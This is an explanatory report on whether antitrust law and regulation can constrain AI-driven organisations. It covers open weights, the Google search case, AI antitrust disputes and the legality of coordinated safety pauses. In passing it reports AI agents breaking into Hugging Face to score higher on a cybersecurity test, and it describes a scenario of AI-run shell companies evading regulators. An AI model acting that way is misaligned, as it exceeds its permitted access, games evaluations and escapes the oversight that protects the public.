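# Can antitrust law and regulation constrain AI-driven organisations as model weights spread?

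## What does it mean to constrain an AI-driven organisation by law?

An AI-driven organisation is one whose products or decisions depend mainly on artificial intelligence. This includes companies that build AI models, firms in other industries that rely on those models, and companies whose day-to-day decisions are made by AI agents, which are systems that plan and use software tools to reach a goal with little human supervision. Governments have long constrained companies through antitrust law and sector regulation. Antitrust law (competition law outside the United States) protects competition by forbidding cartels, the abuse of monopoly power and harmful mergers. Sector regulation sets rules for one kind of activity, such as banking, medicine or road transport, and regulators usually enforce it through permits and inspections. Since 2025 governments have also begun to control access to particular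 AI models, as with a June 2026 order on models made by the American developer Anthropic.

Antitrust law and sector regulation developed around companies with human managers and a fixed address. A trained AI model is a computer file that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run in any country, so copying makes the technology harder for a government to control. AI agents can also take over decisions that used to need a manager, which may make the organisations that use them harder to control.

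### What a government needs in order to restrain a firm

Constraining a firm by law means making it do something, or stop doing something, under threat of a penalty or the loss of a permit. For the threat to be effective, a government needs a legal person it can direct orders to, assets it can seize, a location within its jurisdiction, and conduct it can observe and prove.

A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts and be sued. Human beings and companies both qualify, so a court can order an airline to pay without first deciding which employee to blame. AI agents are not legal persons at present (*Superintelligence and Law*, 2026), so a claim over something an agent did has to be made against a human being or company behind it. It can be difficult to work out which one. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose AI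 assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's action and the human being answerable for it "thin identity", and compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are.

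Assets matter because most penalties on companies are financial, and a judgment for damages is worth little against a defendant that owns nothing. Limited liability deliberately makes recovery harder, since shareholders can lose what they invested but do not normally owe the company's debts. Courts can set that protection aside ("piercing the corporate veil") where the owners have used a company for fraud or injustice. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality for AI, warns that a similar shield for AI systems would worsen a problem that is already difficult in company law.

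Writing about the internet has long dealt with the problem of enforcing laws against people beyond a state's reach. In *Against Cyberanarchy*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith observes that the island of Tobago could pass a law claiming to bind the whole world, but that its effect would depend on Tobago's ability to enforce it. A state can generally enforce its laws only against people or firms that have a presence or assets in its territory, that it can extradite, or against whom it can win a judgment that foreign courts will enforce. In practice, enforcement depends mostly on presence and assets. When the wrongdoer is abroad, a government may still be able to act against someone local, such as an internet provider that carries the traffic.

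The remaining condition is proof. Regulators rely on inspections, company filings, internal documents and witnesses, and corporate guilt often depends on what employees intended. If software ran the company, evidence of intent would have to come from the software's reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents, according to research reported in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026). Even a complete technical record may not settle who is legally responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap".

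A government can fall short on any of these and still achieve a lot. Teaching slides from the World Trade Institute summarise Goldsmith's view as "regulation need not be perfect to be effective". In his view, it has to raise the cost of an activity enough to bring it under acceptable control. For example, most people who could evade a tax or a speed limit with some effort do not bother.

### Three kinds of AI-driven organisation

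On 16 November 2026 the State of California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The suit alleges, as Blycha and colleagues recount, that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. It is clear whom to sue and where, because OpenAI has offices, money and records in the state. The dispute is over what the law required of the company.

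An ordinary firm may rely on AI without building any. Air Canada, for example, put a chatbot on its website. When a passenger brought a claim over what the chatbot had told him, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. The airline was the legal person, and it used the chatbot in its business.

The remaining kind is the AI-run company, in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions, whoever owns it. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, comes close. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes how the start-up Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the premises and handed the shop to an AI agent named Luna. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Luna hired two full-time workers but that Andon Labs is their legal employer. A landlord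 or an employee with a grievance can therefore pursue a conventional company. *Superintelligence and Law* describes a purer case, a hypothetical start-up whose founder uses a team of AI agents instead of hiring people. After the founder's first instructions, the agents act without human oversight. It is uncertain whether the founder would be liable for what the agents did, and in most places it is also uncertain whether a company may lawfully operate with no human in charge.

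### Models, weights and compute

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is stored as a number, called a model weight. During training, the developer feeds the model a vast number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong, until they hold what the model has learned. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

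Running a trained model, known as inference, means giving it a question or task and computing the answer from the stored weights. This also takes specialised chips, though running a model for one user takes far fewer than training it. "Compute" refers to the chips and data-centre capacity needed for training and inference.

Users can reach a model in two ways. With a hosted model, they send requests over the internet to servers that the developer or a partner controls, and the weights never leave those servers. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own or rented hardware, and requests need never pass through the developer. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of their choosing, and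 this can remove safeguards that the developer built in. (Open-weight does not mean open-source in the traditional sense, since many developers publish the weights and keep the training data to themselves.)

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models "come with no undo button". People can copy and share the file indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall it. A licence can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues consider such terms hard to enforce.

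Some of a model's abilities can spread even while its weights stay private. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another by using the other's outputs as training data. This requires an existing model to imitate, so distillation cannot by itself extend the most advanced abilities, but Bengio and colleagues note that it can speed up the spread of existing abilities, including those of hosted models.

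### Market power, activities and access

Antitrust law, sector regulation and controls on access depend on different facts about a company. Suppose a firm sells an AI system that reads medical scans. An antitrust authority would ask whether the firm had fixed prices with its rivals, shut them out of the market or bought them up. A medical regulator would examine whether the system was safe and accurate enough for patients, however many competitors the firm had. A government controlling access would decide whether a particular customer, perhaps a foreign one, could use the underlying model. A national gate is a legal point at which one government can refuse access to an AI capability or attach conditions to it. Examples include an export licence for chips and an order for a developer to withhold a model.

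A firm can therefore comply with one body of law and still break another. An antitrust authority has few grounds to act against a small company with a dangerous product but no market power. A monopolist may hold every permit its sector requires and still break antitrust law.

Antitrust law and regulation also differ in timing. Antitrust authorities mostly act after the harm, though they review large mergers in advance, whereas a company needs a permit or an export licence before it starts the activity. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that rules set in advance are likely to be more effective than later antitrust enforcement, because a small group of entrenched companies controls the technology that AI applications build on.

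Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a related debate between those who would regulate AI models and those who would regulate their uses. The first group wants a few developers to bear the burden of compliance, leaving users free, while the second wants developers to be free to experiment. Sector regulation mostly applies to uses, so it covers a hospital whichever model the hospital has installed. A national gate depends on control over the model or the chips, so it is more vulnerable if that control weakens.

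### The argument that law will lose its grip

The case for pessimism about all of these tools has five premises.

1. Law restrains organisations by acting on identifiable firms.
2. A national gate works only while a capability comes from a few suppliers within the government's reach.
3. Publishing a model's weights removes the supplier from the chain between the capability and its user.
4. Capabilities then spread to other countries and organisations even where one government refuses access.
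5. Company law may hide who, or what, is acting behind a firm.

The argument's conclusion is that antitrust law and regulation cannot constrain AI-driven organisations for long, because any organisation will be able to obtain the capability somewhere and whoever is responsible for its conduct will be able to stay hidden. But each premise can be more or less true, and the conclusion is only as strong as the extent to which they all hold at once.

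The idea that law acts through identifiable firms is the least contentious of the five, but firms vary in how exposed they are. A bank has a licence, deposits and branches to lose, while a company with a rented server and no local staff has very little. Territory matters a lot even online. Goldsmith, in *Sovereign Difference and Sovereign Deference on the Internet*, describes nations' authority over the people, firms and data infrastructure inside their borders as usually effective. A regulator can still inspect a bank that switches from a hosted model to a downloaded one.

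The dependence of gates on a few suppliers has a parallel in arms control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes whatever success nuclear non-proliferation has had to a physical bottleneck, the enriched uranium that the weapons need. Compute is a physical bottleneck for AI. Large clusters of chips can be detected and counted, a few companies dominate key steps in making chips, and sellers can refuse to supply them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judges that access to a trained model is much harder to restrict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two reasons why control over chips could also weaken: better algorithms may reduce the compute that a dangerous system needs, and more countries may learn to make their own chips. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi,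 Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that growth in the number of AI developers also makes control harder.

For the developer, the claim about published weights is almost true by definition. *The Open-Weight Paradox* illustrates this with a US export rule of January 2025, which covered advanced chips and certain closed model weights but excluded weights that a developer had already published. But a user of a large open-weight model still has to buy or rent chips, and a government may be able to regulate whoever provides them. How far the premise holds therefore depends on how much hardware the model needs.

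How far a capability spreads despite refusal depends partly on time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens after one developer has demonstrated a capability. As hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge circulates, the cost of reproducing the capability falls and more actors find it worth acquiring. The capability lag is the time between the first model to reach a level of ability and the first open-weight model to match it. Restricting access for the length of the lag may be worthwhile if others use that time to prepare, for example by repairing the software flaws that a new model can find.

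Even without AI, people often use shell companies, which have little or no business of their own, to hold assets or to hide the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company. Markovic reports a scenario by researchers Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre in which thousands of AI-run companies, registered in the Marshall Islands, do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company for AI agents to run. Identifiable human beings would have to own it, and each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate so that a court could trace the act to the owners.

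## What can antitrust law do to an AI company?

Most laws against cartels, abuse of monopoly power and harmful mergers predate the AI industry, but they apply to an AI developer as they do to a railway or a supermarket. The European Union can also impose duties on the largest online platforms in advance. Such laws can change how a large AI company treats its rivals, though often only after several years. They also make it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down, even for safety.

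### The main powers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law of 1890, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A company cannot break it alone, because the offence needs an agreement between independent parties. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing between rivals, are illegal "per se", meaning a court will not consider any justification. Breaking section 1 can be a crime, and customers who overpaid because of the agreement can also sue for three times their loss (treble damages).

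Section 2 of the same Act forbids monopolisation, which one company can commit alone by using improper means to win or keep a monopoly. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It exempts those that improve production or technical progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction goes no further than necessary and enough competition remains. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position and, unlike US law, can apply to prices that are simply too high. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching either article.

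The US Clayton Act of 1914 forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and companies must notify the authorities of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (Berin, Suzor and Cerione) points to the US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, which warn against mergers that would let a firm limit its rivals' access to something they need to compete. This matters for AI because a company that sells chips or data-centre capacity to AI developers may also build models that compete with theirs.

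The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest search engines, app stores, operating systems and similar services, such as not ranking their own products above those of rivals. The Commission can enforce these duties without defining a market or proving harm to competition, which removes much of the work of an ordinary antitrust case. The Act as passed covers virtual assistants and cloud computing but does not name AI models, so it applies most clearly where a gatekeeper builds AI into a service already on the list. Stucke and Ezrachi observe in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that the big platforms remained dominant despite the Act and years of litigation, though this was an early assessment because gatekeepers had to comply only from March 2024. They also argue, more generally, that keeping a market open to newcomers is much easier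 than reopening it later.

### How a monopolisation case works

On 20 October 2020 the US Justice Department and eleven states sued Google over its search engine. The case is a good guide to what a government has to prove under section 2 and how long that takes.

The government starts by defining a market, meaning a set of products that customers treat as substitutes. In the Google case, one of the markets was general search engines in the United States. A shopping site's search box did not count, since people cannot use it to answer most questions. Markets in AI are harder to define. Berin and colleagues note that courts will have to decide whether chips, cloud services and models are separate markets or a single one. A company that sells most of the chips might have only a modest share of a market that also included cloud services and models.

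The government then has to show monopoly power, usually from a high market share and barriers that keep newcomers out. Google handled about 90% of US search queries. The government also had to prove exclusionary conduct, because a large market share is not an offence in itself. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes this as conduct that can create or prolong a monopoly by weakening rivals, and that either brings consumers no benefit, is unnecessary for the benefit claimed, or does harm out of proportion to it. In 2021 alone, Google paid Apple, Samsung and other companies more than $26 billion, largely to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had used these contracts to maintain its monopoly illegally.

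Finally, the court chooses a remedy. CBS News' *Google remedy hearing on search monopoly begins today* describes the start of a separate hearing in April 2025, at which the Justice Department sought sweeping penalties, including the sale of Google's Chrome browser. In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to order the sale. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement.

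| Date | Step in the Google search case |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2020 | The Justice Department and eleven states sue |
| September 2023 | The trial begins |
| 5 August 2024 | The judge rules that Google broke section 2 |
| 21 April 2025 | The hearing on remedies begins |
| 2 September 2025 | The judge rules on remedies |
| 9 December 2026 | Earliest date the two sides requested for argument on appeal |

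Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states made a similar argument in October, warning that Google could otherwise use the profits of its past conduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict overturned. It argues that it won its position through "competition on the merits", which it says is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the DOJ and Google jointly requested a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

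The case against Google took almost five years to produce a remedy, and after six years it is still not over. AI models change much faster. Google released four in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of software task an AI system can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, that length would have grown about eightfold between the ruling against Google and the remedy.

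A slow antitrust case can still affect a new market if the court looks ahead. ChatGPT appeared two years after the Justice Department sued Google. Berin and colleagues recount that this helped Google, because the judge thought AI companies were better placed to compete with it than any search company had been in decades. But the delay also let him consider AI when he wrote the remedy, and he barred Google from making the kind of exclusive contracts for its AI products that it had made for search.

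Courts have been less willing to break companies up. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies have tried three times to split a major technology company and failed each time. The latest failure was in September 2026, when a judge in Virginia ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but declined to make it sell any of the business. Trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

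### Antitrust cases about AI

In the best-known case over AI supply, a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, an early investor in OpenAI, in California in October 2025 (*Bryant v. Microsoft*). They allege that OpenAI had to buy its computing capacity exclusively from Microsoft, and that Microsoft restricted the supply. According to Berin and colleagues, the subscribers claim this raised the price of ChatGPT subscriptions and made the product worse. Microsoft had loosened the exclusive arrangement in January 2025, so the claim is largely about past overcharging.

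It would be harder to sue a company that refused to supply its rivals at all. US law generally lets firms choose their customers. The main exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case in which the owner of three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado stopped offering a joint pass with the fourth. Slawson sets out the conditions that a court drew from this and later rulings in a case against Facebook:

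- The monopolist must have dealt with the rival voluntarily before, and then stopped.
- It must still sell the same product to other, similar customers.
- It must be giving up short-term profit in a way that makes sense only as an attempt to harm competition.

Slawson applies the test to a hypothetical Microsoft that dominates cloud computing. If Microsoft cut off every AI developer except OpenAI while it had spare capacity to sell, it would probably lose in court. If it moved the capacity to its own AI division and its models improved a lot, it would probably win. If its models barely improved, Microsoft could still say that it was trying to build a better one, and under the Facebook test that might be enough. Slawson concludes that such cases will be very difficult to win. To judge a company's motives, the authorities would need expertise in machine learning and access to training results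 that companies may not publish.

Other disputes are about reaching customers. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the exclusive place that Apple gave ChatGPT on the iPhone. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's terms for WhatsApp, which kept rival AI chatbots off the service. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms that same month, about two months after Meta announced them. It used interim measures, which let an authority halt conduct while it investigates. Interim measures partly answer the complaint that antitrust law is too slow for AI, but an authority needs early evidence of serious harm to use them.

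Regulators have also looked at deals that resemble mergers but are not structured as mergers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI developer, and paid to license its models, but did not buy the company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that this was still a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. In December 2025 the chip designer Nvidia licensed technology from a smaller rival, Groq, and hired its founder.

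In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, also published a study of the large partnerships in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing capacity and engineers, and more expensive for the AI companies to change supplier. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Berin and colleagues report similar worries about the $100 billion partnership that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025.

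### What antitrust law leaves alone

Antitrust law does not limit a company's size. In a 1966 ruling, the US Supreme Court distinguished monopolisation from growth through a better product, business skill or historical accident. If a developer wins the whole market because customers prefer its model, it does not break antitrust law by doing so. American courts also let a lawful monopolist charge high prices, on the theory that the prospect of profit encourages innovation and attracts competitors.

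Antitrust law leaves product safety to sector regulators, consumer-protection agencies and lawsuits by victims. Breaking up a large developer could even leave several companies with the same dangerous technology.

Antitrust law also does not cover most political influence. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. AI companies can therefore jointly ask Congress to slow all of them down, but they could be breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act if they agreed privately on the same slowdown.

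### Can AI companies agree to slow down?

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its training, and employees of several leading developers signed a statement calling on governments to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an AI "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear reaction and said that developers must coordinate to survive.

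A developer that slows down alone may just lose its lead. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of a 2023 open letter that asked every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. A joint pause might work better, but it is formally an agreement between competitors to hold back products. Courts usually treat such agreements as output restrictions, which are illegal per se.

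Felstead tests the law on a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves:

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
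|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a contract with a shared auditor, which can trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's products |
| Developers formally agree to pause together | High, because a court could treat it as illegal per se |

The features that would make a pause effective would also make it easier to attack in court. Developers would need a firm commitment, a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating, and a plaintiff could use all three as evidence of an agreement.

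Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In the leading case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so a court could not hear evidence that it was bad in a particular industry. The Court left room for ethical rules that promote competition. A shared method for testing AI models might qualify if it helped customers compare products. An agreement meant to delay those products would be much harder to defend on that ground.

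Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a disaster would mostly harm people who had never bought the product. But no court has yet ruled on that argument, and a company's lawyers would have to advise it knowing that it could face treble damages and years of litigation.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the legal problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and said Anthropic would do so even if the others did not. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his request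 for the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin.

Six days later, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Huamani (2026) sets out their case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, a report for the Associated Press. The subscribers allege that the four companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. They do not object to a company deciding on its own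 to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be showing that there was an agreement at all. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, a complaint under section 1 has had to contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Musk responded "Dario is right", according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but his concrete promise was to match Anthropic on access for evaluators, which does not by itself hold back any product. Private discussions could be stronger evidence. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already working with the two companies to address safety problems. The legality of that work would depend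 on whether the companies had discussed how to test models or when to release them.

### Should safety agreements have an exemption?

Supporters of an exemption argue that current law discourages useful work as well as cartels. In comments to the US agencies, the International Center for Law & Economics says this harm is hard to see because it consists of projects that companies never start. Its example is a 2025 joint safety test by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only models that were already public. Antitrust concerns may have kept the companies from testing unreleased models together, though they also had commercial reasons to keep those models secret.

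A bill by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would offer AI developers limited protection from antitrust liability. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes an affirmative defence, which a developer that is sued could use by proving that it worked with others in good faith and only to address certain AI security risks. The office's main concern is foreign developers that copy American models through distillation, and its examples of joint work are threat assessments, testing and safeguards. An agreement to delay new models would go well beyond these. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

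Opponents suspect that the largest companies would use an exemption to protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead without an exemption. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race it proposed to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself even if Amodei's concern is sincere. The Trump administration has also been hostile. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and permission to agree on limits among themselves. By October the administration was calling the exemption bid "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

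For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One respondent said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* ruling and argued that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition against safety. A third thought the real solution was to regulate AI in advance. The Chamber chose the experts and printed their answers without names, so the survey offers a sample of informed opinion but may not represent the profession.

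CEI, a free-market research group, notes that the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration without replacing them. ProMarket reports that the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. The lawyer Evan Miller is fairly optimistic about such options, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

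However, guidance and review letters do not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Neither they nor a promise by federal agencies not to prosecute would have prevented the subscribers' suit in September. Companies need a statute for reliable protection. One existing option is the Defense Production Act, which gives a defence to companies that carry out a voluntary agreement under government supervision for national defence purposes. The government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An administration would have to sponsor such an agreement for AI, and the current administration has shown little interest in a negotiated slowdown.

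An American exemption would also leave the companies open to antitrust action in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions in Article 101. The only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers environmental sustainability.

Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger. A company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its competitors, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Amodei had moved in this direction by November, outlining in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) a federal law that would include audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. In the meantime, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six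 weeks, which section 1 allows because the company acted alone.

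## Does AI tend towards monopoly, and do open weights prevent it?

Antitrust law allows one AI developer to win the whole market by making the best model. Some lawyers and economists think AI tends towards monopoly because a model is expensive to train and cheap to copy. Others think rivals will keep catching up, especially those that publish their weights.

### Natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Water supply is a standard example, because two companies that each laid pipes under the same street would together spend about twice as much on pipes as one company and deliver no more water.

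AI models have a similar cost structure. Suppose customers want a trillion answers a year, training a good enough model costs $1 billion a year, and computing each answer costs half a cent. The average cost of an answer is the total spent on training divided by the number of answers, plus half a cent.

| | One supplier | Two suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Computing the answers | $5 billion | $5 billion |
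| Total | $6 billion | $7 billion |
| Average cost per answer | 0.6 cents | 0.7 cents |

The second supplier raises the total cost by about 17%. If training cost $20 billion, the average cost would be 2.5 cents with one supplier and 4.5 cents with two, an increase of 80%. The tendency towards monopoly therefore depends on the size of the training cost relative to the rest of the market.

Two suppliers may also struggle to coexist. Once both have paid for training, each can win customers by undercutting the other, until the price is close to half a cent and neither can recover its training costs. If one leaves the market, the other can raise its prices.

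*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the training bill is small. Its rough figures for a product like ChatGPT are $1 billion for training, $5 billion for running the model and more than $10 billion in revenue. That revenue would cover the running costs and several competing training runs, but competition would reduce it, and the figures leave out research and failed experiments. Under the strict definition, the market in the table is still a natural monopoly, because a second training run always adds to the cost. The essay is therefore more persuasive as an argument that the extra cost is affordable than as an argument that AI is not a natural monopoly.

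### The case for concentration

In their 2024 paper *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman divide the AI supply chain into four layers. Their market share figures are from 2021 to 2023.

| Layer | Market structure | Obstacles for a new firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 80–95% of the market for AI graphics chips. TSMC did more than half of contract chip manufacturing. | Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest chips, at up to $200 million each. |
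| Cloud computing | Amazon had 30–40% and Microsoft about 20%, with Google third. | Data centres are expensive, and customers find it costly to move. |
| Models | A few well-funded developers | Training is expensive, and good data can be hard to get. |
| Applications | Many firms, with new ones appearing constantly | Firms depend on the companies that supply models and computing. |

Some cloud customers said they would not change provider even for a 20% discount. They would have to rewrite software and retrain staff, and some providers charge customers to take their data out. Narechania and Sitaraman also worry that companies operating in several layers, such as Google, could favour their own products. They recommend rules like those for railways and utilities, such as a duty to serve all customers on equal terms.

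Goldstein and Salib accept that chips and cloud computing still look fairly concentrated, although AMD, Intel and Google are trying to compete with Nvidia. Their argument leaves out those markets, so even if they are right about models, a chip or cloud company could have monopoly power.

Using AI also has economies of scale. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* describes how a developer with twice as much compute could more than double its output. Running twice as many copies of its model would be enough to double output, but the developer could also use the extra chips to train a better model, so that each copy produced more. The increase in supply might lower the price of that output, which would reduce the gain.

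A more radical argument concerns the size of the companies that use AI. Many industries reward size, yet companies tend to stop growing at some point. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argues that this is because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees have their own interests, so a large company spends a lot on monitoring them and suffers when they hide information or pursue their own careers.

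Dai then imagines a company whose workers are all copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the mental work people do. If every copy faithfully served the chief executive, most of those costs would disappear and the company could grow far larger. Dai suggests that a country might put its whole economy under one such system to outcompete other countries.

The argument assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably loyal to one person, and it covers only the costs that come from conflicting interests. Copies of an AI would still need to exchange information, and they could all make the same mistake. The argument also does not imply that one company would dominate. If several companies could obtain similar AI, they might all grow very large and compete with one another. But antitrust law would do little to constrain a firm that became enormous through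 internal growth.

### The case against

Goldstein and Salib base their argument on three features of the market for general-purpose models. The most important is that followers can catch up cheaply. Large improvements in performance require many times more training compute, so a rival that spends much less can still make a model nearly as good. Training methods also improve. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $350 million a year later and $125 million after two years.

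OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a clearly better model, V3, for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the research that made the low cost possible.

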